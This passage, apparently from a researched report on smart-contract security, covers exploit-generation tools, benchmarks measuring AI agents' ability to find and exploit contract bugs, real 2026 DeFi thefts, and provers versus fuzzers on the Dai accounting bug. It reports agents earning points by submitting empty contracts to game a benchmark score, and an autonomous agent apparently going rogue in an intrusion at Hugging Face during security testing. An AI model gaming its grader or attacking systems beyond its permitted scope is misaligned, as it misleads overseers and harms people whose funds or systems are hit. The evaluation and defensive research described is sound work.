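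The sender has to trust the people who run the channel. Some services show details of a pending trade to outsiders who bid for the right to trade immediately after it, and those details can be enough for a sandwich attack. The network also sometimes discards a block after broadcasting it, which exposes the private transactions inside. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz et al., 2026) identified 30,607 sandwich attacks on private Ethereum transactions between July 2023 and June 2026, all by seven bots. Discarded blocks exposed another 2,875 transactions to attack.

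Thieves can also use private channels. If the channel doesn't leak, the exploit becomes public only after the theft is complete, so neither copying bots nor defenders watching the mempool can intervene. A defense that relies on seeing the attack in advance is therefore a poor substitute for removing the bug.

### Generating exploits from code

Researchers had also built tools that did not need an existing transaction to copy. Ether can leave a contract only through a few low-level instructions, and teEther (Krupp and Rossow, 2018) looks for four of them. Two send ether directly, and the other two run another contract's code as if it were the contract's own, which lets an attacker insert an instruction to send the ether away.

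teEther reconstructs the possible paths through the program from its bytecode and picks out those that reach one of these instructions with a destination the caller might control. It then uses symbolic execution, the technique behind Oyente, to collect the conditions for following each path. It also requires that the money go to the attacker and that the attacker receive more than they paid in. If a solver can satisfy all the conditions together, its solution gives the exact transactions to send. This is much more useful than an Oyente warning because anyone can check it by running the exploit.

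Krupp and Rossow ran the tool on the 38,757 distinct contracts on Ethereum at the end of November 2017, and it produced exploits for 815 of them (2.1%). They then tested the exploits that didn't depend on other contracts against copies of the affected accounts on a private network. Of 1,769 attempts, 1,564 (88%) took ether. Where the source code was public, the causes were often trivial. In a contract called `Owned`, the function that set the owner was named `owned`. At the time, Solidity recognized a setup function only if its name exactly matched the contract's, so the lowercase letter made it a public function that anyone could call to become the owner.

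The tool examined one contract at a time, tried sequences of at most three transactions, and looked only for ways to steal ether. In the faulty token that doubles Alice's balance, teEther would find nothing, because the theft puts a wrong number in the token's own records and moves no ether. It also could not have found the February 18 attack on bZx, which depended on the behavior of several protocols at once.

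Later tools could handle several protocols but needed more manual work. DeFiPoser used a solver to search for profitable combinations of trades, taking about six seconds on average. Qin and colleagues note in their comparison of exploit generators that people first had to put considerable work into modeling each application mathematically. *FlashSyn* (2022) reduced that work by using formulas to approximate what each contract function does, searching for a profitable sequence of calls, and refining the formulas when they proved inaccurate. It took 555 seconds on average and found an attack on every protocol in its test, but five of these had already suffered flash-loan attacks and the rest were training-course exercises with deliberate vulnerabilities.

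None of these programs could take a protocol that nobody had attacked, work out what its rules were for, and devise a way to break them. That took skilled people, who were few compared with the number of contracts. At least until AI agents started reading contracts in 2025, a flawed protocol could therefore hold money for years before anyone found the flaw.

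## AI agents that find and exploit contract bugs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that it can use repeatedly while working on a task. Given a contract, an agent can read the code, guess at a flaw, write an exploit, run it on a copy of the blockchain and revise the exploit if it fails. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often agents succeed, with results ranging from every contract tried to none. Much of the variation comes from how researchers set up their tests.

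### SCONE-bench

In December 2025, Xiao and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. The cases come from DeFiHackLabs, a public repository that reproduces past attacks as runnable scripts. The team left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people.

For each case, the agent works on a fork, a private copy of the blockchain at a chosen block, including all other contracts. It receives the target's source code and balances, a tool that finds the best route for swapping one token for another, and 1,000,000 units of the chain's native currency. It has 60 minutes to find a bug and write an exploit. The exploit counts if it increases the agent's balance by at least 0.1 ether (or 0.1 BNB), a threshold that excludes trivial trading gains. Because software checks the balance,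 nobody has to judge whether a written bug report is correct.

The team gave ten models up to eight tries at each contract. Together they exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%), for $550.1 million in simulated money. But people had discussed many of these attacks online for years, so the models may have learned the answers in training, a problem known as contamination. A stricter test used only the 34 contracts attacked after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 did best, exploiting 13 of the 20 contracts attacked after its own cutoff.

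A year earlier, agents had exploited 2% of the post-cutoff cases and taken $5,000. Xiao and colleagues calculated that revenue had doubled about every 1.3 months. The dollar trend is less reliable than the success rate because one rich target can change the total by millions, and two bugs supplied 92% of the post-cutoff money. One was in a token called FPC, from which GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Opus took more because it emptied every exchange pool that listed the token. Revenue reflects this difference in thoroughness, which a success rate misses.

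Anthropic repeated the test in May 2026 with 12 contracts whose attacks became public after January 1, 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight tries each. Anthropic had held this model back from general release because of its hacking ability. Its exploits took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model's, and it was the only model to exploit a protocol called Makina. Twelve cases are too few to show that the model never fails, since a model that failed on one contract in ten would still have a 28% chance of a perfect score.

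### Scanning contracts that nobody had attacked

Every contract in SCONE-bench has a bug. Real attackers don't know which contracts are vulnerable, so they must also pay to examine the sound ones. On October 3, 2025, Xiao and colleagues measured this cost by running Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 contracts with no known bugs, again only in simulation. They selected these from the 9.4 million contracts deployed on BNB Smart Chain in the previous six months, keeping only tokens with published source code, at least one trade in September and at least $1,000 available in exchange pools.

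Both agents found two new bugs, worth $3,694 in total. One was in the reward estimator that credits its caller with extra tokens. The other was in a token-launching service that collects trading fees for a beneficiary chosen by each token's creator. If the creator chose nobody, the contract let any caller withdraw the fees to any address. A prover could have caught this mistake by checking one short rule, that only a beneficiary chosen by the creator can receive the fees.

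The researchers got no reply from the first contract's developers and found no way to contact the second's. A volunteer rescued the money that the first bug put at risk. Four days after the agents found the second bug, a real attacker exploited it and took about $1,000.

GPT-5 was the cheaper of the two, at $3,476 for the whole scan, or $1.22 per contract. To see when such a scan pays, let *c* be the cost of examining one contract, *p* the fraction of contracts in which the agent finds an exploitable bug, and *v* the average amount it can take. The expected profit per contract is *pv* − *c*, so the attacker breaks even when

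$$v = \frac{c}{p} = \frac{\$1.22}{2/2849} \approx \$1{,}738$$

The two exploits earned $1,847 on average, which left a profit of $109 each, or $218 for the whole scan.

Such a small profit could easily have been a loss. The first bug was worth about $2,500, so if GPT-5 had found only that one, the scan would have lost nearly $1,000. The rate *p* is also uncertain because it is estimated from only two finds. A 95% confidence interval for the expected number of finds in a scan of this size is about 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the break-even amount between roughly $480 and $14,000. The calculation also leaves out the researchers' time and the risk that a bot copies the exploit.

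Other factors favor the attacker. The first bug would have earned nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take. An attacker could also skip contracts that look unpromising. Over four generations of Claude models, spanning about six months, the amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about two thirds. If *c* fell by the same proportion, the break-even amount would drop to about $580.

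Gervais and Zhou (2025) estimated in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* that if one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable, scanning becomes profitable for attackers when the average exploit is worth $6,000, but for defenders only at $60,000. An attacker keeps everything, while a defender who reports a bug for a reward receives only part of the money at risk. A reward of 10% would account for the whole tenfold gap.

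The disadvantage applies to people who search other people's contracts for rewards. A project that checks its own code doesn't have to pay for thousands of unrelated scans, and a hundred runs at GPT-5's average price would have cost it $122. It must run them while it can still change the code.

### Tests with lower scores

OpenAI's web page *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presented a benchmark, built with the investment firm Paradigm, of 117 serious bugs from 40 audits. The benchmark tests whether agents can detect, patch and exploit the bugs. In the exploit task, agents attack contracts on a new, empty chain instead of a fork. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on this task, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. The accompanying paper counts 120 bugs and gives slightly different scores. Agents did worse at detection, partly because they sometimes stopped after finding a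 single bug. The paper concluded that the main difficulty was finding bugs, not exploiting them.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026), a study from the security firm BlockSec and Zhejiang University, disputed this. About 36 of the 40 audits dated from before August 2025, so the models might have seen the findings in training. The team therefore collected 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, when every model they tested had already been released. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the bug in 13 (65%) of the 20 cases the team could grade for it. Six bugs were found by nearly every agent, and four were found by none.

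The team then gave five agents up to six hours to exploit each of the 22 contracts on a fork. All 110 attempts failed. The agents spent most of their time reading code and querying the chain without settling on a plan. Some gave up after failed transactions, and others could not work out the necessary sequence of approvals, flash loans and contract calls. These results suggest that agents could often recognize a bug but not know how to profit from it.

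In June 2026, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CYBERCHAINBENCH*, presented a larger collection of 541 thefts on nine chains. For the exploit task, they told the agent what type of bug the contract had and which function contained it. Within 30 minutes, the agent could submit as many exploits as it liked to a tool that reported their profit. Its score for each case was

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{agent's profit}}{\text{original thief's profit}},\ 1\right)$$

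The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, had an average score of 43.7% over 200 cases, at $2.39 each. It took $57.4 million in simulated money at a total cost of less than $500. An earlier version of the score gave 0.3 points to any exploit that compiled, and agents earned them by submitting empty contracts.

Agents were much worse at repairing contracts. A patch had to stop the original attack and still let past legitimate transactions go through. A patch that rejects every call, for example, would meet the first requirement but fail the second. No agent met both in even a quarter of the cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of them also preserved normal use.

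### Why the results differ

| Test | Set-up of the exploit task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2025 thefts | Fork, eight tries of 60 minutes, no hints | 13 of 20 contracts |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2026 thefts | Local simulation, eight tries, no hints | 12 of 12 contracts |
| OpenAI, audit findings | New local chain, no hints | Score of 71.0% |
| Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026 thefts | Fork, up to six hours, no hints | 0 of 22 contracts |
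| Huang and colleagues, 2020–2026 thefts | Fork, 30 minutes, type and location of bug given | 43.7% of the thief's profit, on average |

Newer models generally do better, with scores on EVMbench rising from 33.3% to 71.0%. But Opus 4.6 exploited none of the 22 contracts in BlockSec's test, even though its predecessor, Opus 4.5, exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts in SCONE-bench. Opus 4.6 also averaged 37.4% in CyberChainBench, so BlockSec's test must have been harder.

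One likely cause is starting capital. An agent that starts with 1,000,000 ether does not need a flash loan, and arranging the money was one of the steps at which BlockSec's agents failed. A real attacker has to solve this problem, but only once, because standard flash-loan code would work for many targets.

The number of tries also matters. If an agent has probability *q* of exploiting a contract in one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁸, or 57% when *q* = 10%. Allowing eight tries is reasonable because a failed simulation costs an attacker only the model's fee. But an agent with a 10% chance per try should have succeeded about 11 times in BlockSec's 110 attempts, so the number of tries cannot be the whole explanation.

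Hints help agents exploit contracts a great deal. Peng, Wu and Zhou cite an experiment from the EVMbench paper in which GPT-5.2's exploit score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% when the agent was told which mechanism was broken. The score reached 95.8% with further hints about the grading. CyberChainBench's agents also had a tool that showed them how much they had earned after each attempt.

BlockSec's zero result also has technical caveats. The team accessed the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, and could not rule out that it supplied unofficial versions. The experiments ended on March 8, 2026, before Anthropic tested Mythos Preview. The results are good evidence that an ordinary agent in early 2026 could not rob a live protocol without further preparation, but a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with a better model and custom tools.

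These scores don't measure the chance of exploiting a contract picked at random, because all the benchmarks consist of contracts with known bugs. In the live scan, the agents found exploitable bugs in 2 of 2,849 contracts, or 0.07%. OpenAI also notes that widely used contracts often receive far more scrutiny than the code in EVMbench and may be harder to exploit.

Contamination affects some tasks more than others. Huang and colleagues compared thefts from before 2025 with later ones. Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% on the older thefts to 20.9% on the newer ones, but its exploit score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. To detect a bug in this benchmark, an agent only had to name its type and the function responsible, which it might remember from an article, while an exploit required working code.

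In *Beyond Copying*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of copying. They rebuilt old cases as small local protocols, then changed the conditions for reaching the bug, for instance by requiring users to register before making a deposit. The bug remained, but the published exploit no longer worked. Two models with internet access exploited 51.6% of the original versions and 62.3% of the most heavily changed ones. The increase may be due to chance, but we would expect a sharp drop if the agents had only been reciting old answers. When the researchers supplied the published answer, success rose to 85.2% on the originals and 72.1% on the changed versions.

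In the same study, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 65.2% of 305 exploit tasks within an hour, at an average cost of $0.21. Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download, succeeded on 27.9%. Restricting access to the strongest models therefore doesn't stop thieves from using AI to write exploits, at least for simpler protocols.

### Evidence from real thefts

In January 2026, an attacker robbed Truebit, whose contract was about five years old and had no published source code. The contract sold the project's token for ether and also bought it back. It had an integer overflow bug. As DL News explains, a result too large for the available storage wraps around to a small or negative number, much as a car's odometer returns to zero after its highest reading. On Ethereum, a number has 256 binary digits, so an addition without a safety check produces

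$$(a + b) \bmod 2^{256}$$

The attacker chose inputs that let them create an enormous number of tokens for almost nothing, then sold the tokens back to the contract for ether.

A tool can look for overflow, like reentrancy, without knowing what the contract is for. Developers and auditors now check new contracts rigorously for overflow, but those checks don't protect old code that is still running and holding money.

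According to Rekt's *Truebit*, the same wallet had robbed another protocol, Sparkle, twelve days earlier. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* treats the earlier theft as a sign that the attacker was scanning contracts systematically. It lists three other victims and their losses: Trusted Volumes ($5.9 million), Aperture Finance ($3.2 million) and Ekubo ($1.4 million). An article published by LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange, cites a total from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis of $36.7 million stolen from protocols without published source code. The article also quotes a warning that attackers are using language models to decipher bytecode at scale. Bytecode is slow for people to read, which had given such contracts some protection.

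This is a plausible account of how Truebit's attacker found the bug, but there is no direct evidence for it. Systematic scanning is older than AI agents, and teEther did it in 2018. Anthropic's tests are also evidence against the idea that an agent carried out the Truebit attack alone. Of the models Cheng and colleagues tested, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview exploited Truebit, and neither was on the market in January. An attacker using AI at the time would probably have needed another company's model, more tries or some skill of their own.

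The number of thefts rose sharply during 2026. Chaliasos (2026), in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, cites monthly counts by the security company PeckShield:

| Month in 2026 | Hacks counted |
|---|---|
| January | 16 |
| February | 15 |
| March | 20 |
| April, May and June | About 40 each |
| August | 50, a record |

August's losses were $136 million, about half of July's. Chaliasos, who works at the auditing firm ZK Security, argues that AI has made smaller protocols worth attacking. In his view, AI only has to reduce the work of understanding the code, forming ideas and writing the exploit, not complete an attack alone. The break-even formula implies the same shift, because a lower *c* makes attacks worthwhile at a smaller *v*.

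More frequent and smaller thefts could have causes other than AI agents, such as a few skilled groups working through old contracts by hand. NOMINIS (2026), a company that tracks cryptocurrency crime, reported that the main targets in June were contracts their developers had retired but that were still running, which would fit either explanation. The counts also depend on which incidents are included. NOMINIS listed 11 major incidents in June, while PeckShield counted about 40.

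Some specialists expect AI to matter more in fraud than in exploiting code. One quoted in the LCX article pointed to its use to impersonate support staff and influencers and to fake video calls.

Investigators have had better evidence in conventional computing. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, concluded that an autonomous agent had carried out an intrusion into its systems from start to finish. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the agent broke in during security testing. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes how a researcher spent about two weeks watching a hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies. The campaign cost an estimated $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026), or less than $50 per company.

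In both cases, someone could observe the attacker at work. A blockchain records every transaction in a theft, but not how the thief found the bug or wrote the exploit. A person and an agent could submit the same transaction, so the public record alone will rarely show whether AI was involved.

### Browsers, operating systems and other software

Xiao and colleagues argue that their findings extend well beyond blockchains. To exploit a contract, an agent has to trace how a program runs, test extreme inputs and use tools over many steps, and these skills apply to any software. They expect that as costs fall, attackers will examine every piece of code that could lead to something valuable, including forgotten login libraries and obscure logging services. Attackers would start with open-source programs, then move to proprietary ones as agents get better at reconstructing how they work.

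Cheng and colleagues' results from May 2026 support part of this argument. The ExploitBench benchmark uses 41 patched bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution for 21 of them, meaning it could run code of its choice inside the browser process. No other model in the same test environment did this for any of the bugs. A second benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 patched bugs in the Linux kernel, V8 and other widely used programs. With two hours per bug and some standard defenses switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended bug in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

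In both tests, the researchers gave the agent information about the bug, whereas SCONE-bench's agents had to find bugs themselves. The results therefore show that skill at writing exploits carries over to conventional software, but not what it would cost to search that software for unknown bugs.

Contracts are also unusually convenient targets for an agent. An attacker can copy the entire chain, including the victim contract and its balance, and experiment in private until an exploit works. A company's servers and data are rarely available to copy, so attackers must do much of their experimenting on the live system, where a failed attempt may alert someone. An agent attacking a contract can also use the profit from each attempt to judge its progress. Huang and colleagues found that agents often earned nothing for many steps, then took the maximum profit soon after a small test succeeded.

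Public source code makes less difference than one might expect. In CyberChainBench, 21% of the contracts had only bytecode. Attackers can also take money directly from systems other than contracts. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports a warning from India's cybersecurity agency that attackers were using AI to abuse trusted business procedures and trigger payments.

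At a bank, people can question a payment. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, the security specialist Schneier calls this kind of human process a security feature and considers smart contracts a bad idea because they have no such process.

Contracts are also harder to repair than browsers. A browser maker can send users a new version, but only 153 of CyberChainBench's 541 cases involved contracts with replaceable code. If a defender's agent finds a bug in a contract whose code can't be replaced, the developers can at best warn users or try to move the money before a thief does. For these contracts, cheap bug-finding helps the defender mainly before deployment, which is also when a proof is most useful.

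## How provers and fuzzers handle an error in the Dai stablecoin's accounting

Dai is a stablecoin that people create by borrowing it against collateral. About $6.5 billion of it existed in May 2022. MakerDAO, the organization that managed it, reviewed every code change, hired outside auditors and paid rewards for bug reports. It also ran fuzzers, which try many generated transaction sequences in search of one that breaks an invariant, and had formal proofs of what individual functions did. Even so, a basic accounting equation turned out to be false. The developers had known the equation since at least 2018 and thought they could prove it. *When Invariants Aren't*, by Barry and Kirstein, describes how Certora's prover found a counterexample. A fuzzer later found it too, so the two methods can be compared on the same error.

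### The fundamental equation of Dai

Every Dai corresponds to a debt. Borrowers owe most of it, against collateral locked in accounts called vaults. The rest is bad debt, which the protocol has to cover itself. MakerDAO calls the resulting balance the fundamental equation of Dai:

$$\sum_u \text{dai}_u = \sum_{i,u} \text{tab}_{i,u} + \text{vice}$$

Here dai is the balance of user *u*, tab is what *u* owes against collateral of type *i*, and vice is the total bad debt. In words, all Dai in existence should equal all vault debt plus all bad debt.

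The contract that keeps these accounts, called the Vat, can't update every vault each time interest accrues. For each collateral type it stores a normalized debt, `Art`, and a multiplier, `rate`, that grows with the interest. After two years at 5%, the rate is 1.05² = 1.1025, so someone who borrows 110.25 Dai adds 100 to `Art`. In terms of the stored numbers, the equation is

$$\text{debt} = \text{vice} + \sum_i \text{Art}_i \cdot \text{rate}_i$$

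where debt is the recorded total of all Dai.

Two functions change a rate. `init` opens a new collateral type by setting its rate to 1, and it refuses to run unless the rate is 0, which its developers took as a sign that the type was new. `fold` adjusts the rate to charge interest and changes the recorded total to match. But `fold` can also lower a rate, even to 0, and then `init` will run a second time:

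| Step | Art | Rate | Vault debt (Art × rate) | Recorded Dai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `init` opens the collateral type | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A borrower draws 100 Dai | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| `fold` lowers the rate to 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `init` runs again | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |

No funds were at risk. Only MakerDAO's governance and contracts it trusted could call `fold` and `init`. Governance could already do much worse damage, after a delay that gave users time to leave. If governance had run this sequence, vaults would have owed more Dai than existed, so borrowers would have struggled to repay and Dai's price might have risen above a dollar. The contract had been live since November 2019, and the equation was about four years old.

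MakerDAO's earlier proofs could all be true despite this bug. Its repository *k dss* contains two claims about each function's bytecode. For `heal`, the first is that four stored numbers fall by the same amount if certain conditions hold, and the second is that the call fails if they don't. A similar claim about `init`, that it changes a rate of 0 to 1, would be correct. The bug only shows up in a property of the whole contract.

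### From bytecode to a proof or a counterexample

The Certora Prover takes a contract's bytecode and a specification of the property to check. As Certora (2022) explains in a white paper, it first translates the bytecode, which works on a stack of unnamed numbers, into an intermediate form in which every value has a name. It then analyzes this code for facts that simplify the later steps, for example that a write to one table of balances can't overwrite an unrelated variable. Finally, it combines the code and the property into a logical formula that is true for those inputs and starting states that would make the code break the property.

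For `init` and a single collateral type, let *a* be the normalized debt, *d* the recorded Dai and *v* the bad debt, and let the rate change from *r* to *r*′. The formula is

$$\underbrace{r = 0}_{\text{check in init}} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{d = v + a r}_{\text{true before}} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{r' = 1}_{\text{effect of init}} \;\wedge\; \underbrace{d \neq v + a r'}_{\text{false after}}$$

The prover passes this to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. Since *r* = 0, the second condition reduces to *d* = *v*, and the last one requires *a* ≠ 0. One solution is therefore *d* = *v* = 0 and *a* = 100. The prover translates this solution into a counterexample, in this case a call to `init` on a collateral type that has debt but a rate of zero.

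If `init` had also checked that the normalized debt was zero, the formula would have included *a* = 0. The solver would then have found that no values satisfy the formula, which would have proved that `init` preserves the equation. The solver can also run out of time before reaching either result. Certora's tool then picks a point where the program branches, looks for a violation on each branch separately, and keeps splitting until it reaches a set depth.

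So far this covers a single call. To cover any number of transactions, the prover uses induction, as in the token proof. It checks that the equation holds right after deployment, then tries to prove for each function that if the equation holds before a call, it also holds afterwards.

The induction step covers every state in which the equation holds, including states that the contract can never reach. If no sequence of calls could produce a zero rate with remaining debt, the counterexample for `init` would have been a false alarm. The usual way to rule out false alarms is to strengthen the invariant, here by adding that a collateral type with a rate of zero has no debt. The prover would then have reported a counterexample for `fold`, which can break the new condition. MakerDAO's developers skipped this step because they knew the code well enough to see that `fold` could produce the state.

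The contract has no variable for the total vault debt, so the specification adds a "ghost" variable that exists only in the proof. Whenever the code writes a new `Art` or `rate`, the ghost changes by the corresponding amount. Barry and Kirstein did not prove that the contract's own running totals were correct, so passing the check would not have proved the full equation, but one valid counterexample was enough to refute it.

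### How approximations weaken a proof

Certora's white paper claims that a successful check mathematically guarantees the property, but *Prover Approximations*, in the company's manual, warns that the tool's simplifications can cause it to miss real bugs.

The prover simplifies a loop when it can't determine how often the loop repeats, replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body (one by default). Certora's *Loop Unrolling* gives the example of a function that counts up to *n* one step at a time and returns the result. With two copies of the loop, the analysis is only valid for *n* up to 2. The prover normally reports any larger *n* as a violation, so the user knows the result is incomplete. In "optimistic" mode it ignores larger values, and would accept the false claim that the function always returns less than 5.

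Users can also replace a complicated function with a summary, such as one stating that the function returns an unknown number and changes nothing. This often prevents a timeout, but the proof depends on the summary being right. Calls to unknown contracts always need a summary because the prover has no code to analyze. The safest summary allows for the call doing anything, including changing the caller's own records. It never hides a bug, but it discards everything the prover had established about the contract's state, which leads to false alarms.

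Certora's *The Methods Block* describes a milder default for most unknown calls, which may change other contracts in any way but leave the caller's storage unchanged. This assumption rules out reentrancy, so a proof that relies on it would not cover the bug in The DAO unless the user had another reason to believe callbacks were harmless, such as the test that Grossman and colleagues developed.

A badly written rule can pass on any code. An example in Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* assumes that a number is both greater than 2 and less than 1. No such number exists, so there can be no counterexample. The prover can detect these "vacuous" rules. Certora also has a tool that makes small changes to a contract and reruns the proof. If an altered contract still passes, the specification may have a gap.

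Solvers also often time out when multiplying two unknowns, as in `Art` × `rate`, though they handle sums well. Hozzová, Bendík and colleagues call this a major obstacle in *Overapproximation of Non-Linear Integer Arithmetic for Smart Contract Verification* (2024) and study two workarounds in Certora's prover. One replaces the products with conditions that involve only linear arithmetic. The other lets the variables take any real value instead of only whole numbers. Every whole-number counterexample is also a real-number one, so if the solver shows that no real-number counterexample exists, the property is proved. But the solver may return a false counterexample, such as √2 for *x* · *x* = 2. Both workarounds can waste a user's time with false counterexamples, but unlike optimistic loops, they can't hide a bug.

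### Other provers and the labour they need

Provers differ in which form of a program they check and in how much people have to write. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou, 2026) compares most of the tools below, with the main exception of SMTChecker, the prover built into the Solidity compiler.

| Tool | What it checks | What people write |
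|---|---|---|
| SMTChecker | Solidity source code | Assertions inside the contract |
| Halmos, hevm | Bytecode, by symbolic execution | Tests or assertions |
| Kontrol | Bytecode, using the KEVM definition | Foundry tests, with extra facts for harder proofs |
| Certora Prover | Bytecode | Rules and summaries in Certora's own language |
| KEVM | Bytecode, using a complete definition of the EVM | Detailed claims about each function |
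| Lean and other proof assistants | Anything with a mathematical definition | Until recently, most of the proof |

SMTChecker needs the least work, but it reads source code, so it can't detect compiler bugs like the one behind the 2023 Curve hack. Halmos, hevm and Kontrol suit developers who already write tests. They use symbolic execution, as Oyente did, so a test that transfers 30 tokens can become one that covers every amount. All three have trouble with loops. *Formally Verifying Loops* (Schaffranek, 2024) describes a fixed limit on repetitions, which Certora's prover also uses, as an incomplete but practical solution. Outside Ethereum, the Move Prover automatically checks Move programs against their specifications.

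KEVM takes more skill to use. Park and colleagues used it in 2020 on the contract that collects deposits from Ethereum's validators. They proved that the underlying algorithm was correct, wrote a description of what the bytecode should do at each step, and proved that the compiled contract matched it. They also found several bugs in the compiler for Vyper, the contract's language. But they had no machine-checked proof that the description followed from the algorithm, so a person still had to judge that.

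MakerDAO later hired the security company Veridise to examine a version of the Vat for another blockchain, StarkNet. According to Veridise's *Find out why MakerDAO chose us for crypto security*, two senior scientists and an engineer spent 14 person-months on the project between July 2022 and February 2023, which included both reviewing and verifying the code.

### Fuzzing sequences of calls

A fuzzer runs the program instead of reasoning about it. Echidna, Medusa and Foundry, three widely used fuzzers for Ethereum contracts, deploy the contract on a simulated chain and call its functions in random order with random arguments. As they run, they check the invariants, which developers write in ordinary Solidity. If an invariant fails, the fuzzer tries to shorten the sequence of calls that broke it and prints the result.

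Most purely random calls fail immediately, for instance because the caller has no tokens. Fuzzers get better results by reusing constants from the code and by saving and varying call sequences that reached new parts of the program. Developers help by writing handlers, small functions that turn random numbers into plausible calls. A handler for deposits might first give the caller some tokens and then limit the deposit to that amount. However, the fuzzer will never try a call that the handlers exclude.

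*Find Highs Before External Auditors Using Certora Formal Verification*, a practitioner's guide, points out that fuzzing and formal verification both depend on choosing useful invariants, so experience with fuzzing carries over to proofs. Certora's users must, however, learn a separate language for writing invariants.

In 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits, which makes the fuzzer Echidna, tested whether fuzzing could replace provers. *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* reports that the team picked two widely advertised bugs that Certora's prover had found, the first of which was the one in Dai. The team wrote a function that adds up `Art` × `rate` over all collateral types and another that compares the result with the recorded total. Echidna found a case where the two differed in less than a minute on a computer with an ordinary i5 processor.

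The second bug was in Compound V3, a lending protocol. The code tracked an account's collateral assets in 16 bits but checked them with an 8-bit mask, so it ignored some of the assets. An account with enough collateral could therefore be liquidated. Echidna found the bug within minutes by making random deposits and comparing each asset's recorded total with the sum of users' collateral.

Trail of Bits concluded that fuzzing gives results similar to those of provers with much less skill and time. It recommended provers only for teams that had already fuzzed many invariants and knew which of the remaining ones would benefit from a proof. It also struggled to find other public examples of bugs that only formal verification had uncovered.

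The experiment shows that a fuzzer can find these bugs quickly once someone has written the right invariant. But the team knew in advance which properties would fail, whereas MakerDAO had used fuzzers for years without finding the exception. Trail of Bits, which was promoting a new service that writes invariants for clients, estimates that writing good invariants is 80% of the work.

Researchers first verified pseudocode for the deposit contract, and Park and colleagues went on to verify the bytecode. This weakens one of Trail of Bits' arguments against proofs, which cites the contract as a case in which researchers verified pseudocode instead of the real program.

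Companies that sell formal verification use fuzzers too. Runtime Verification, which makes KEVM and Kontrol, concedes in *The Engineered Chaos Bugs Fear* that full verification can be expensive and slow, and describes using fuzzing successfully on the user interfaces of financial applications.

### Which bugs favour which method

If one random sequence has a chance *p* of triggering a bug, the chance that at least one of *N* independent sequences triggers it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The same formula applies to an AI agent's repeated tries.

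Some bugs are easy for a fuzzer to find because many inputs trigger them. *fuzz vs fv showdown*, a comparison of fuzzing and formal verification, describes a rounding discrepancy that occurs whenever a calculation with three signed numbers has a negative result. Four of the eight combinations of signs give a negative result, so *p*, the chance that one random run triggers the bug, is 1/2. Three runs have an 87.5% chance of finding it.

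Triggering the Dai bug requires four calls in the right order. If a contract has ten functions and the fuzzer picks each with equal probability, a given sequence of four comes up on average once in 10,000 attempts. `fold` must also receive exactly the number that cancels the current rate. If the fuzzer reuses constants from the code and picks the right one in 1 of 20 cases, each attempt finds the bug with probability *p* = 1/200,000, and a million attempts will find it with a probability of 99.3%. If the fuzzer drew the number evenly from all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, *p* would be about 10⁻⁸¹, which is too low for any feasible number of attempts. A solver can calculate the number from the equation *r* + *x* = 0.

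An earlier MakerDAO bug, in a voting contract called DSChief, was harder for both provers and fuzzers. *Using automatic analysis tools with MakerDAO contracts* reports that exposing it required a call with a specific hashed address. A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that a fuzzer has almost no chance of guessing a matching value, and a solver can't work backwards from the result.

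Fuzzing works better than proof when the code contains long loops, a lot of multiplication or calls to many other contracts, because these force a prover to approximate or make it time out, while a fuzzer just executes the code. Proof works better when the dangerous inputs are rare but easy to calculate.

Solana Compass' *Breakpoint 2025*, notes on a talk by Certora's Pamina Georgiev, describes a vault on the Solana blockchain that held 19 tokens for 10 shares. A user who redeemed 6 shares should have received 19 × 6/10 = 11.4 tokens, rounded down to 11, but the vault paid 12. A fuzz test passed 100,000 times, while the prover found the error in about 30 seconds.

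The arithmetic makes this example less convincing as a case for proof. If the vault simply rounded up, it would overpay on almost every withdrawal that didn't divide evenly, and a fuzz test that compared the payment with the correct amount would have failed within a few runs. The test passed 100,000 times, which suggests that it checked a weaker property or used unsuitable inputs. Either problem can also occur with a prover.

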